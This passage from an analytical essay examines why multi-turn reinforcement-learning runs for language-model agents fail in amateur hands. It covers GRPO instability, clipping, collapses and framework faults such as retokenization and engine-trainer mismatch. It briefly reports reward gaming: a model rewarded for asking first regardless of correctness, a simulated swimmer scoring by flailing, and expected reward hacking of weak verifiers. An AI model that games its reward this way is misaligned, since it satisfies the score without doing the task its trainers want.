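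The way GRPO calculates advantages explains why nobody noticed. Suppose that four rollouts in a group of eight ask first and four guess. In the engineers' scheme, with correctness stuck at 0, asking earns 0.6 and guessing earns −0.4. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. That is a strong training signal, but it has nothing to do with whether the code is correct. As more rollouts ask first, the average reward climbs towards 0.6, much as it would in a working run. Someone who saw that the correctness score was zero could easily conclude that the tasks were hard. In the guide on HKU SPACE AI Hub, the engineers recommend plotting how much each part of the reward varies within a group, because a part that never varies has no effect on what the model learns, whatever its weight.

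Errors also compound, because a damaged model collects bad training data, which damages it further, as walkinglabs' *Reinforcement Learning Training Debug Guide* explains. Microsoft (2026) reports that in long runs with tools, failures often build up gradually and surface only when few options for recovery remain. By then, the cause may have occurred many updates earlier. Each lesson can take an entire run, and people who never discover that a run was broken learn nothing from it.

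### What experiments on simulated robots found

Researchers knew about these problems before anyone trained language models as agents. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained small neural networks to move simulated robots. They ran one program ten times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. They averaged the runs in two sets of five, and the two curves differed so much that someone using a statistical test would have concluded they came from different methods. Three published versions of an algorithm called TRPO, run with the same settings, scored about 1,939, 834 and 205 on one robot task. In another task, a simulated swimmer could earn a respectable score by curling up and flailing, which was visible in the video but not in the learning curve.

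In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced part of the problem to details in the code. The standard program for PPO contained nine adjustments, such as rescaling the rewards, that the original paper barely described or left out. When they compared PPO with its predecessor, TRPO, these adjustments accounted for most of PPO's gain. Anyone who had programmed PPO from the paper alone would have got a weaker method, with no error message to warn them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites later work that lists 37 details needed to reproduce PPO's results on Atari games.

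Amateurs now start from a language model that already has some ability, rather than a network with random weights. Some of the nine adjustments concern those initial weights or PPO's second model, which GRPO doesn't use. Libraries handle many of the other details. Wang and Ammanabrolu got stable learning from PPO, GRPO and RLOO, so the choice of algorithm may matter less than it used to.

But older training faults can recur in language models. The survey for economists singles out programs that treat an attempt cut short by a time limit as if it had ended naturally. Such a program assigns a value of zero to everything that would have followed, which corrupts the training. AWS describes a similar fault when a length limit cuts off a language model's reply. The verifier scores the unfinished attempt, and the model learns to avoid approaches that would have worked with a higher limit.

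### How know-how becomes software

The optimists' best reply is that experts can turn their know-how into software and are already doing so. AWS's reference page lists 28 settings and gives defaults for all but the choice of model. It also tells users to detect cut-off replies by looking for lengths that cluster exactly at the limit. The engineers who found the broken code test suggest an automatic check that would flag the same fault in anyone's training run.

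Companies are also taking over more of the work. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI launches multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agent model customization* (2026) describes a service that lets customers train agents without building their own infrastructure. AWS says that a related product, Amazon Bedrock, opens this kind of training to everyday developers "without requiring deep machine learning (ML) expertise". Salesforce AI Research's *SFR-VibeTrain* calls training "still strangely artisanal", but it also announces an assistant meant to supply the skill users lack.

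Software is best at catching faults that look the same in every project. For example, a part of the reward that never varies is useless whether the agent issues refunds or writes code. But a person has to supply the rules specific to a project, such as a particular shop's refusal to refund sale items. AWS engineers write in the SageMaker guide that "the choices that decide whether you get a reliable agent are yours". AWS sells the service, so it has little reason to exaggerate how much customers must still do.

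The case for specialists is also incomplete, because none of these accounts reports how often novices fail or how many recover. They mostly describe mistakes by professionals with good tools, which suggests that novices will make the same ones. Once the engineers had found the cause, the fixes were simple, such as a different bonus rule, a corrected example or one more plot, but it took experience to suspect a run that looked healthy.

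### Where the two views part

Neither side has much reason to dispute that a careful beginner can reproduce a published recipe, or that a general agent usually takes a team. They disagree mainly about own-task agents, and on six points:

- Stability: optimists trust the default settings to keep a run on course. Specialists expect collapse, the loss of ability that the model had already gained, and doubt that a novice would notice it in time.
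- Systems: free libraries run their own demonstrations well. They may need expert repairs when an amateur brings a different harness, slow tools or rollouts of very uneven length.
- Hardware: a LoRA adapter fits on a consumer GPU, but it may not learn enough from the number of rollouts that its owner can afford.
- Rewards: optimists expect people who can test software to write sound verifiers, whereas specialists expect reward hacking.
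- Honest measurement: many amateurs report gains. Some of these may come from luck, an easy test or a weak baseline.
- Substitutes for skill: it is unclear whether a hosted service or an AI coding assistant can catch a mistake that the customer has not noticed.

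## Does training stay stable in inexperienced hands?

A training run can fail even when the environment, the verifier and the hardware all work. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents that search the web and write reports, notes that PPO and GRPO train stably when the model gives a single response but often become unstable over many turns. The reward then falls, slowly or all at once, and the model begins to write invalid responses.

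Whether default settings can protect a beginner from this depends on what causes it.

### How far one update may go

Training software often collects a large batch of rollouts and makes several updates from it, for example four updates from 256 rollouts, using 64 each time. By the second update the model has already changed, so it is learning from rollouts that a slightly older version wrote. (Staleness, when rollouts wait through many updates, makes the gap wider.) The software corrects for the difference with the importance ratio, which it computes for every token:

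wₜ = probability of token t under the current weights / probability of token t under the weights that wrote it

If the old weights gave a token a probability of 20% and the current weights give it 24%, the ratio is 1.2.

Clipping limits how far one batch can move a token. For each token, the software tries to increase the smaller of two numbers:

w × A and clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A

Here A is the rollout's advantage, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, a token that starts at 20% probability gets no further push upward past 24% if its rollout succeeded, or downward past 16% if the rollout failed.

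These limits apply to each token separately, but an agent's rollout may contain thousands of tokens. How likely the current model is to write the whole rollout, compared with the old one, depends on all the ratios multiplied together. Suppose that every ratio is 1.001, far inside the limits:

| Tokens in the rollout | Product of the ratios |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | about 22,000 |

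Clipping never acts here, even though the current model is 22,000 times as likely as the old one to write the longest rollout. This is an extreme case, because real token ratios fall on both sides of 1 and partly cancel. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *RTPO* that an exact correction would weight each rollout by the full product of its token ratios, but the variance of this product grows so fast with length that the correction is useless in practice. Correcting token by token keeps the updates manageable, but the error grows as rollouts get longer.

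GSPO takes the geometric mean of the ratios in a response and clips the response as a whole. CISPO and SAPO loosen the limits, so that tokens outside the range still influence the update. *ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared all three on ALFWorld, the simulated household. CISPO and SAPO learned faster than GRPO at first but collapsed at around update 130, while GSPO kept improving slowly. When those two collapsed, the share of well-formed commands dropped sharply, and both the gradients and the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of an earlier version, exploded.

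The researchers traced the collapse mainly to failed rollouts whose tokens had already become much less likely. Ordinary clipping stops lowering the probability of such tokens, whereas the looser methods can keep lowering it. Lowering one token's probability raises the probability of the others, even if they are no better. Excluding these rollouts from the updates raised the success rate from 25% to 77% with SAPO and from 54% to 79% with CISPO.

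### What sets off a collapse

Loose clipping is only one of the causes researchers have proposed. The best known is entropy collapse, a loss of variety in the model's output. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is 0 when one token is certain and 0.69 when two are equally likely. Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy because the model repeats what has worked. If entropy falls too far, the attempts within most groups earn the same reward, so the model can't learn from comparing them. The charts then show both entropy and the spread of rewards within groups falling. Trainers usually respond by selecting tasks the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and by limiting supervised fine-tuning beforehand. According to Shi and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning reduces entropy quickly.

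The RAGEN paper describes one route into this state, which it calls the Echo Trap. A reward based only on the final result is the same whether the model reasoned well or got lucky. If a model writes a few stock phrases, skips the actual reasoning and happens to succeed, the update reinforces those phrases. The model then repeats them, tries fewer alternatives and is less likely to find anything better. Entropy and the variance of the rewards drop sharply together. RAGEN, which is a system for training agents, counters this by keeping only the rollouts that show the model still exploring, judged by how uncertain the results are. Shi and colleagues report that this helps PPO more than GRPO, because PPO's second model smooths out the rewards. The remedy is therefore weaker for GRPO, the method most amateurs use.

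Other collapses begin with a malformed turn. Tool replies differ from most of the text a model saw in its original training, and the model may respond with a fragment, repeat itself or stop early. SimpleTIR, another training method, calls these void turns. The model reads each one before it writes the next turn, so later turns go wrong as well. The charts show a falling share of valid responses, and the remedy is to discard every rollout that contains a void turn. *T²PO* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this remedy on WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.1 million products, and reported a success rate of 76%. Its own method, which also catches well-formed turns that achieve nothing, reached 82%.

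Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, found the most complete collapse. They trained two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion weights, on 300 tasks from BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model uses several tools to answer a user's successive requests. Training collapsed because GRPO made some control tokens far too likely. These tokens mark, for instance, the start of a tool call or the end of the model's turn. In the smaller model, stray tool-call markers first appeared in ordinary sentences. Later, the model wrote only an opening tool-call marker followed by an end-of-turn marker. The reward fell suddenly, and the KL divergence shot up and stayed high. Over 300 training steps, the smaller model's average score fell from 3.5% to 0 and the larger model's from 12.5% to 1.5%.

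The smaller model could still use tools after training. On a second benchmark, where tool calls use a different format from the one in training, it scored 24.75%, close to the untrained model's 26%. On the same benchmark in the training format, it scored 0, while the untrained model scored 31.6%. An amateur who saw only the zero would probably misdiagnose the problem.

The usual remedy is to begin with supervised fine-tuning, which worked for the smaller model. That model scored 16.75% after fine-tuning alone and 17.25% after fine-tuning and GRPO, so nearly all of the gain came from imitation. The larger model scored 20% after fine-tuning but fell to 0 after GRPO. Hao and colleagues attribute the drop to a formatting mismatch. Qwen3 models normally write out their reasoning before they act, and switching this off requires an empty reasoning section in the prompt. The reinforcement learning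 prompts included this section, but the fine-tuning examples did not. Alternating the two kinds of training was safer. When the researchers periodically fine-tuned the models on correct solutions to tasks that every rollout had failed, the scores were 20% and 23.25%.

All these scores come from the end of training, but the larger model had done much better partway through. Someone who saves copies of the weights during a run can go back to a good one, provided they don't use the held-out test to choose it.

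The last cause is the one reward that every turn shares. Li and colleagues, in their work on RTPO, break down the difference between a rollout's reward and the average reward, as seen from any one turn:

reward − average = luck after this turn + value of this turn + effect of earlier turns

Suppose a model solves a task half the time. In one rollout, an early mistake cuts its chance of success to 10%. A clever search then raises the chance to 30%, but the rollout still fails. The difference from the average reward is −0.5, which is the sum of −0.4 for the early mistake, +0.2 for the search and −0.3 for later luck. The search should get +0.2, but before rescaling the rewards, GRPO assigns −0.5 to everything in the rollout.

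Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Turn-PPO* that this flaw, together with the noise in GRPO's estimates, over-trains the easy turns until the model collapses. They reached this conclusion partly by ruling out other causes on WebShop, using a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights that reasoned at length before acting. To test whether entropy collapse was the cause, they stopped dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, as other researchers had recommended, and the run still crashed. The spread of rewards during training did not fit that explanation either. This is decent evidence against entropy collapse in one setting, although the spread of rewards measures entropy only indirectly. Removing the penalty for drifting from the original model made almost no difference, and using more tasks with fewer rollouts each only delayed the crash.

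Their remedy is PPO, whose second model can estimate the chance of success at every turn. PPO did not crash in any of their settings, but it needs more memory, and the second model needs a learning rate about five to ten times as high as the main one's. Small changes to either rate could ruin a run. A much simpler remedy in the same experiments was to switch off the long reasoning. The same model then trained normally with plain GRPO and earned an average reward of 0.78 on WebShop, while the best version of PPO with the reasoning on reached only 0.55.

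### How often standard training fails

The five teams tested GRPO under quite different conditions:

| Study | Model size (billions of weights) | Tasks | Result with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Turn-PPO | 1.7, 3 and 7 | WebShop and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Crashed in 3 of 5 settings |
| Wang and colleagues, ARLArena | 4, with a check at 8 | ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban, mathematics with tools | Usable scores on all four tasks |
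| Wang and colleagues, T²PO | 4 and 8 | ALFWorld and WebShop | Average success of 69–81% over three seeds |
| Hao and colleagues | 1.5 and 1.7 | BFCL-V3 | Scores near zero with both models |
| Li and colleagues, RTPO | 8 | Mathematics and search questions | Average score rose from 37% to 54% |

These results don't show how often training fails. Researchers who propose a remedy have a reason to pick settings in which GRPO performs poorly. The researchers also weren't novices, and most had better equipment than an amateur would. ARLArena used NVIDIA's H200 and B200 data-centre GPUs, T²PO used eight H100s, and RTPO used software that distributes training over several GPUs. Hao and colleagues don't state their hardware.

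Results also depend on luck. The T²PO paper reports each experiment over three random environment seeds. On WebShop, the four-billion-parameter model's success rate was 68.6% ± 4.1 points with GRPO and 81.6% ± 0.4 points with T²PO. The larger model was no steadier with GRPO, at 69.5% ± 8 points. But on ALFWorld, the smaller model's results varied by only 0.6 points with GRPO, less than with T²PO. Three seeds are too few to measure these spreads accurately.

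GRPO can give different results even in similar setups. ARLArena reports a 62% success rate on ALFWorld for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO, while T²PO reports 77%. Two researchers worked on both papers, and both teams used verl and began with supervised fine-tuning on the model's own best attempts. Since specialists working this closely together got baselines 15 points apart, a novice whose run falls 15 points short of a published figure can't tell from the gap alone whether anything is wrong.

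### Do the fixes work on a new task?

A fix helps a beginner most if it works on a new task without adjustment. ARLArena offers the best test, because Wang and colleagues ran the same methods on several tasks. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62 | 58 | 84 |
| GRPO, averaging within each response first | 73 | 51 | 69 |
| GRPO, replacing groups with equal rewards (DAPO) | 50 | 46 | 82 |
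| Clipping whole responses (GSPO) | 79 | 72 | 82 |
| Comparing actions taken from the same state (GiGPO) | 81 | 57 | 83 |
| GiGPO with DAPO's replacement | 61 | 77 | 86 |
| All three ideas combined (SAMPO) | 93 | 78 | 89 |

Clipping whole responses transfers best of the single changes. It helped a lot on two tasks, lowered the score slightly on the third, and also improved the mathematics results. The others are less reliable. Replacing groups in which every rollout earned the same reward is a well-tested improvement in mathematics, and it raised the mathematics scores here too, but it lowered GRPO's scores by about 12 points on both ALFWorld and WebShop. The researchers think that early in training, many groups fail completely because the model gets the format wrong, and that replacing these groups removes examples from which the model would learn the right format.

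SAMPO, the team's own method, came first on all three tasks. However, these figures don show how the methods perform without tuning, because the researchers started each method with its default settings and then searched for better ones until the success rate settled. The search mattered because the results were very sensitive to the clipping limits. Tightening GSPO's limits by one step raised success on ALFWorld by 3 points, and tightening them by one more step lowered it by 10.

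Repairs for a collapsing run were just as unpredictable. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model raised SAPO's success rate from 25% to 48% but lowered CISPO's from 54% to 38%. Making each update from a larger share of the batch raised SAPO's rate to 64% and lowered CISPO's to 22%. Both methods had collapsed at about the same point with similar symptoms, so a beginner could not have told from the charts alone which repair to choose.

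Preparation improved results at least as much as the choice of algorithm. Before comparing methods on ALFWorld, ARLArena added supervised fine-tuning on the model's best attempts (21 points), a penalty for malformed output (7 points) and a penalty for drifting from the original model (18 points) to plain GRPO. Together these added about 46 points, compared with 30 for replacing GRPO with SAMPO. By contrast, Hugging Face's library leaves out the drift penalty by default, and removing it hardly mattered in the Turn-PPO experiments. Even if that default is right on average, it can lower a user's score by 18 points on a particular task.

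All five studies used Qwen models, and three used WebShop. The shop owner who wants an agent for refunds would be trying the fixes on a task that none of the teams tested. If she chose another company's model, the model would also be one they hadn't tested.

### Progress or a missing default

Between February and August 2026, researchers published SAMPO, T²PO, two ways of mixing supervision into tool-use training, and RTPO. Each paper reports that its method beat existing ones, and each explains the instability differently. T²PO attributes it to "hesitation", in which the model keeps reasoning or acting without learning anything new. It cuts reasoning short once the model's uncertainty stops changing, and regenerates turns that barely change that uncertainty. RTPO attributes the instability to a mismatch between the text the model reads during rollouts and during training, along with shared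 rewards and outdated rollouts.

Optimists can fairly call this progress. Two years earlier, hardly anyone was training language models over dozens of turns, and now several teams have found causes of instability and ways to remove them. Their explanations may also describe different steps of the same process. A malformed tool call makes a rollout fail, training on that failure makes its tokens less likely, and if the limits on updates are too loose, the next updates make those tokens even less likely.

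But the evidence doesn't yet show which method to recommend to a beginner. SAMPO scored higher than T²PO on ALFWorld (93% against 90%) and lower on WebShop (78% against 82%), but these results come from separate experiments whose baselines differed by more than these gaps. RTPO hasn't been compared with either on the same tasks. It is also hard to use at home, because it works backwards from the last turn, restoring the environment at each turn and generating a new set of continuations from there. With ten turns and seven continuations per turn, that is 70 partial rollouts for each original one, and the environment has to be able to save and restore its state at every turn.

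An experiment by the RTPO team suggests that giving the model a fuller history may help more than finding a new algorithm. In the main comparison, the model saw a shortened history during rollouts. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, an older method called SeeUPO got 20% right and RTPO got 33%. With the full history, SeeUPO rose to 73% and a version of RTPO to 67%, which the researchers attribute to the fuller history. With so few questions, the order of the two methods means little, but the difference between shortened and full history is too large to be chance.

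The results for T²PO were similar. With a fixed cap on the length of its reasoning, which takes one line in a settings file, the model reached a 79% success rate on WebShop, within 3 points of the full method. Without the supervised fine-tuning at the start, T²PO's own success rate fell from 82% to 61%. The studies agree less about algorithms than about preparation, which means showing the model the right format first, keeping its reasoning short, and making sure it reads the same text in rollouts and in training. Even with this preparation, training can fail because of one empty section in a prompt, as it did with Hao and colleagues' larger model. Still, a tutorial can teach these steps, and software can partly check them.

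### How many failed runs an amateur can afford

Three in five runs crashed in the Turn-PPO experiments, and Li and colleagues found that the crashes were systematic. Starting the same run again will probably produce the same crash, so an amateur has to find out what to change, and testing each guess takes another run. If the crashes were random, an amateur could simply repeat the same run, and would need two and a half attempts on average to get one that finished.

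The time and money needed to test a choice of settings depend mostly on the length of the task. With AWS's default settings and two-minute rollouts, each update takes 21 minutes, so a collapse at update 130, as in ARLArena, would come after almost two days. Trying three learning rates and two clipping limits with three seeds each takes 18 runs. At 50 updates per run, that is nearly two weeks of continuous computing, and most of those runs would stop before a late collapse could appear. Prime Intellect's name-sorting example takes little more than an hour per run, so 18 runs would fit into about a day. Trial and error is therefore practical for short tasks. An amateur with a long task may only have the money for two or three runs, and copying someone else's tested settings is then the only sensible plan.

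Watching the run closely saves some of this money, but the reward curve is a poor guide. CISPO and SAPO had the best-looking curves early on, and both collapsed. A falling share of valid tool calls and a sudden rise in the KL divergence or the gradients are more useful warnings. Reading twenty of the model's outputs every few updates may be better still. In the tool-use study, stray markers appeared in ordinary sentences before the model collapsed, and someone who knew nothing about importance ratios could have spotted them. This favours the optimists, since software can also count malformed replies and stop a run automatically. But early warning only limits the damage, because the person still has to work out why the replies went wrong.

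### Short tasks with a capable base model

The optimists' strongest reply is that these collapses come from hard cases, which most amateurs don't need to train on. The evidence largely supports them. In the RTPO experiments, GRPO alone raised the model's average score from 37% to 54%, with gains on seven of eight benchmarks. In the Turn-PPO experiments, GRPO trained a three-billion-weight model on WebShop to an average reward of 0.72, close enough to the 0.75 from the best version of PPO that a novice would have had no reason to want anything better.

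The worst failures also started from the weakest models. Hao and colleagues' two models solved 3.5% and 12.5% of the test tasks before training. If the smaller model, at 3.5%, had the same chance on every task, it would have failed all eight attempts in about three quarters of its groups, leaving those groups with no training signal. Weights & Biases recommends a starting success rate of at least 30%, so an amateur following that advice would not have started either run.

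Sokoban gives less reason for optimism. In the Turn-PPO experiments, GRPO training crashed on this puzzle with a three-billion-parameter model and also with a seven-billion-parameter one. In ARLArena, a four-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on the same kind of puzzle solved 84% of the test cases. The puzzles and settings may have differed between the two papers. The preparation also differed, since the ARLArena model had first learned from its own successful attempts and lost reward whenever it broke the required format. A beginner can copy both steps, but must first learn that they matter.

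Beginners also cannot always tell beforehand which cases are hard. In two Qwen3 runs on WebShop that differed only in the use of long reasoning, the run with long reasoning, which is on by default, crashed, while the other trained without trouble.

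## Do open frameworks take care of the systems engineering?

Some runs fail even though the algorithm and its settings are sound, because the software gives the trainer an incorrect record of what the model did. These faults seldom produce an error message. The reward may rise for days before it falls, and an amateur will then probably blame the learning rate rather than the software.

Open frameworks now include nearly all the software a training run needs. Whether that is enough depends on how well the parts work with a combination of model, harness and task that their developers never tried.

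### The path of one rollout

Suppose the owner of the web shop is training a model to handle refunds. The harness starts with a list of messages with her instructions and a customer's request. A chat template, a short script supplied with the model, turns the list into one text with markers that show who is speaking, and a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. An inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang, which runs models quickly, generates the reply and records the probability of each token. A parser looks for a tool call in the reply, and a sandbox, here an isolated copy of the shop's system, carries it out. The harness adds the result to the messages, and the cycle repeats. After the trainer updates the model's weights using the scored rollouts, the framework copies the new weights to the engine.

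The natural way to program this loop is to store the conversation as text and convert it into tokens again at every turn. *Token-In, Token-Out Done Right* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's community pages, calls this "the loop everyone writes first". But different tokens can spell the same text. In an example from LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), which describes the training framework Miles, a model generates "Hello" as "Hel" and "lo", and the tokenizer converts the text back into a single token. The trainer then adjusts the probability of a token the model never generated. A similar mismatch occurs when the parser reads a compact tool call and the template rewrites it with a space after every comma.

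The safe method is to keep the model's original tokens and add new ones only at the end. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* explains that the engine can now return the exact tokens, but only if the user asks for them. A developer who connects an existing agent through the usual web interface without knowing about this option gets only text.

Converting the whole conversation again can also break the mask that keeps tool replies out of the update. The framework then has to rebuild the mask from the markers, which differ between model families, and if it misplaces a boundary, the model is trained on the shop's database replies.

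Chat templates can cause a less obvious fault, in which the trainer and the engine work from different texts. The standard templates of reasoning models such as Qwen3 and Kimi K2 delete the model's earlier reasoning whenever a new user message arrives. Some harnesses send terminal output, or notices such as "Parse failed", as user messages, and according to LMSYS, each of these erases reasoning that the model had written. GLM-4.7 has a different problem. It ends a turn with a marker for the type of message that should come next, but the harness may then add another type. Miles has separate corrections for GLM-4.7 and Qwen3, and after every rollout it converts the conversation to tokens again and compares the result with the tokens it stored.

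The two articles leave different impressions of how much a user has to worry about. *Token-In, Token-Out Done Right* reports that 18 of the 19 chat templates tested handled tool replies correctly, and that Qwen3's needed a change to one line. The test is about a dozen lines of code and anyone can run it on a new model, but it covers only tool replies. A harness that also inserts user or system messages needs the fuller method, which the Miles developers have checked for most of the models they support but not for DeepSeek's. If the harness summarises earlier turns, neither method can fully repair the record. The article recommends training only on what the model wrote after the last summary, which may be a few hundred tokens out of tens of thousands.

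A parser can do harm by executing malformed tool calls instead of rejecting them. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 13 malformed turns for the model Qwen3.5, each with one flaw such as a missing tag, and ran them through the training paths of four public frameworks. Prime-RL still executed a call in 8 of the 13, slime and Miles in 10 each, and SkyRL in 7 of the 10 that applied to it. One turn gave the same parameter twice, first with a command that lists files and then with one that deletes a folder. Several parsers kept the second value and ran the deletion command.

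This leniency makes sense for a deployed agent, because a customer doesn't care about a missing tag, but it is a mistake in training. If a rollout with a malformed call succeeds, the update makes that call more likely, and the calls can get worse until the parser can no longer repair them.

A sandbox can also fail when the model has made no mistake. In three of their training runs, Liu and colleagues counted final sandbox errors in 0.13%, 0.14% and 7.7% of rollouts. At the 7.7% rate, nearly half of all groups of eight rollouts would contain at least one such error if the errors were independent. If the verifier scores the affected rollouts as failures, GRPO makes everything the model wrote in them less likely.

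The last stage, the weight refresh, causes trouble mainly in asynchronous training, where the engine keeps generating rollouts while the trainer works. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open libraries, explains that developers accept this to avoid leaving the training GPUs idle. In synchronous training, which is simpler, those GPUs wait while the engine generates rollouts, and one batch of 32,000-token rollouts from a model with 32 billion weights can take hours. Griggs and Moritz warned in 2025 that overlapping generation and training may destabilise learning.

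One reason is the engine's cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already read. When new weights arrive in the middle of a rollout, the cache still holds results from the old ones, so the next token comes from a mixture of two versions of the model. Liu and colleagues found that caches ten updates old shifted token probabilities by almost six times as much as rounding alone. AReaL recomputes the cache after a refresh, while PipelineRL reuses it because its developers saw little harm from doing so in single-turn reasoning with a more conventional model.

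The other reason is staleness, meaning the number of model updates that pass before a rollout is used for training. The company Applied Compute separates the updates that pass before a rollout enters the training queue from those that pass while it waits there. Many frameworks discard rollouts beyond a certain age, and these will mostly be the slow ones, which probably come from harder tasks.

### Why the engine and the trainer disagree

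Even with identical tokens and weights, the engine and the trainer give the same token different probabilities. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed this on a model with 32 billion weights, using vLLM to write rollouts and a common training program called FSDP. For some tokens, one program computed a probability of 1 and the other 0.

Rounding explains much of the difference. Most training uses a 16-bit number format called BF16, which covers a huge range of sizes but with less precision. The next number after 1 that it can represent is about 1.008, compared with about 1.001 in FP16, an older format. The engine generates one token at a time, while the trainer processes the finished rollout in parallel with different code. They therefore do the same sums in different orders and round them differently, and the errors accumulate over a long text.

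These errors bias learning because the engine decides which tokens appear in the data. Suppose the engine writes a certain token in 20% of attempts, while the trainer puts its probability at 10%. The token turns up twice as often as it would if the trainer's version of the model had written the rollouts, so its successes and failures count double. Multiplying its contribution by 10/20 corrects this. But if the engine gives a token a probability of 0.1% and the trainer gives it 50%, the factor is 500, and that one token can dominate the update. Truncated importance sampling, the remedy that Yao and colleagues proposed, therefore caps the factor:

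factor = min(trainer's probability / engine's probability, C)

With C set to 2, the rare token counts twice instead of 500 times. This factor is separate from GRPO's importance ratio, which compares the trainer's newer weights with its older ones.

The cap brings back a little of the bias. The alternative is to use a single factor for the whole rollout. Li and Liu call this the purest method in theory, but it has the same weakness on long texts as multiplying GRPO's token ratios together.

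*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes both corrections. As usually implemented, they add about 25% to the computation needed for training. They also leave a "deployment gap", because training improves the model as the trainer computes it, but customers use the model as the engine computes it. The paper instead proposes switching both programs from BF16 to FP16, which takes a few lines of code. In its experiments, this made training more stable with several algorithms and model families, in two frameworks, and with LoRA adapters.

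Switching to FP16 does not make the model itself any better. Before training, a small model scored about the same on competition mathematics in both formats. FP16 also rounds very small gradients to zero unless the software scales them up first, which mainstream frameworks can do automatically. Qi and colleagues call BF16 the root cause of the mismatch, but that may be too strong for newer models. The Arctic-SWE researchers got good agreement with Qwen3.5 while leaving most of the model in BF16. They used a 32-bit format for a few sensitive values, including the running memory that the model rewrites at every token.

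Frameworks adopted the correction quickly. By late August 2025, Yao and colleagues listed verl, slime, SkyRL and OpenRLHF among those that had added it. verl's documentation now treats the rounding mismatch and stale rollouts together, as two ways the model that generated the data can differ from the one being trained. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports that the correction works even when the engine runs a heavily compressed copy of the model, which helps anyone short of memory. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* goes further and describes a run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model in which the engine and the trainer matched bit for bit.

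A beginner may still not benefit. In Swift, another open framework, even the measurements that would reveal a mismatch are off by default, and someone who has never heard of the problem has no reason to turn them on. Software updates can also bring the mismatch back. The Arctic-SWE paper cites a case at the company Nebius, where a new version of the serving software changed how the engine filtered the tokens it could choose from. Training got worse until the engineers restored the old settings.

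### The Arctic-SWE stress test

The best evidence on how these faults combine comes from an experiment that the software company Snowflake and three American universities published in October 2026. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers can check for a broken program by testing whether the model can memorise a few examples. Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to agents. They picked 160 programming tasks that the model Qwen3.5-4B had solved at least once in four attempts, then trained it on them repeatedly. The tasks came from R2E-Gym, a public collection of faults in real software. If the training system works, the model should learn to solve nearly all of the tasks and keep solving them.

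They used one server with eight B200 GPUs, six for generating rollouts and two for training. Each update used 32 tasks with five rollouts per task, and a rollout could run to 100 turns and about 131,000 tokens.

Forgetting can limit a model's success rate, however long the run. Suppose that in each update the model learns a share g of the tasks it cannot yet solve and forgets how to solve a share d of those it can. Its success rate then levels off at g/(g + d). If it learns 10% and forgets 2%, that limit is about 83%. More data would not remove the limit, because the model would forget some of the new tasks too. Real learning is less regular, but the formula shows how a run can improve quickly and still level off before the model can solve every task.

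The researchers first adapted two published examples to their model and tasks, and both reached about 70%. The asynchronous one, from Prime-RL, collapsed by the eleventh pass through the tasks. The synchronous one, from SkyRL, dropped to 36% at update 29, when the share of rollouts in which the model submitted an answer fell from 96% to 61%. It recovered within two updates, so its failure was much milder. Rounding probably wasn't the cause, since the mismatch between engine and trainer stayed low throughout.

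They then repaired the process in stages:

| Version | Result on the 160 tasks |
|---|---|
| Prime-RL example, adapted | About 70%, then collapse by pass 11 |
| SkyRL example, adapted | About 70%, brief fall to 36% |
| Reward only for valid, submitted rollouts | 74.5%, then collapse from pass 42 |
| The same, with a check of the raw tokens | About 80%, with a peak of 87%, and no collapse |
| The same, with the system repairs | 93% in passes 100–150, 96% in passes 200–230 |

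The first repair changed how the harness handled malformed turns. Many harnesses respond to a malformed turn with a hint and let the model continue, so if the rollout succeeds, the malformed turn receives a share of the reward. The new rule ended a rollout with a reward of 0 at the first invalid format or repeated tool call, or when the budget ran out. This worked at first, but format errors later spread because the rule checked each call only after the parser had cleaned it up. It missed 6 of the 13 malformed turns. The second repair checked the model's original tokens and rejected all 13.

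The remaining repairs dealt with the asynchronous system. One made the engine and the trainer store Qwen3.5's running memory with the same precision. The researchers measured the mismatch by averaging w − ln w − 1 over all tokens, where w is the trainer's probability for a token divided by the engine's. The average is 0 when the two agree. The repair reduced this average from about 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, roughly equivalent to shrinking the typical error in a token's probability from 2.4% to 1.5%, and did not slow generation. Another repair recomputed the caches after every weight refresh.

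The third system repair fixed uneven load across the six engines. The software kept each rollout on one engine to reuse that engine's cache, without checking how busy the engine was. In one run, a single engine had 186 requests at once while the others had 8. Its cache overflowed, which slowed it further. A slow rollout held up the rest of its group, and whole groups became too old to use.

After the researchers sent each group to the least busy engine and limited the load on each engine, the number of rollouts thrown away per update fell from 27 to 0.8. Average staleness fell from 3.1 updates to 2.0, and the time per update fell from 22 minutes to 11.6. The mismatch between engine and trainer also shrank by about a third. No error message had pointed to the problem, so an amateur would have seen a slow run and might have rented more GPUs.

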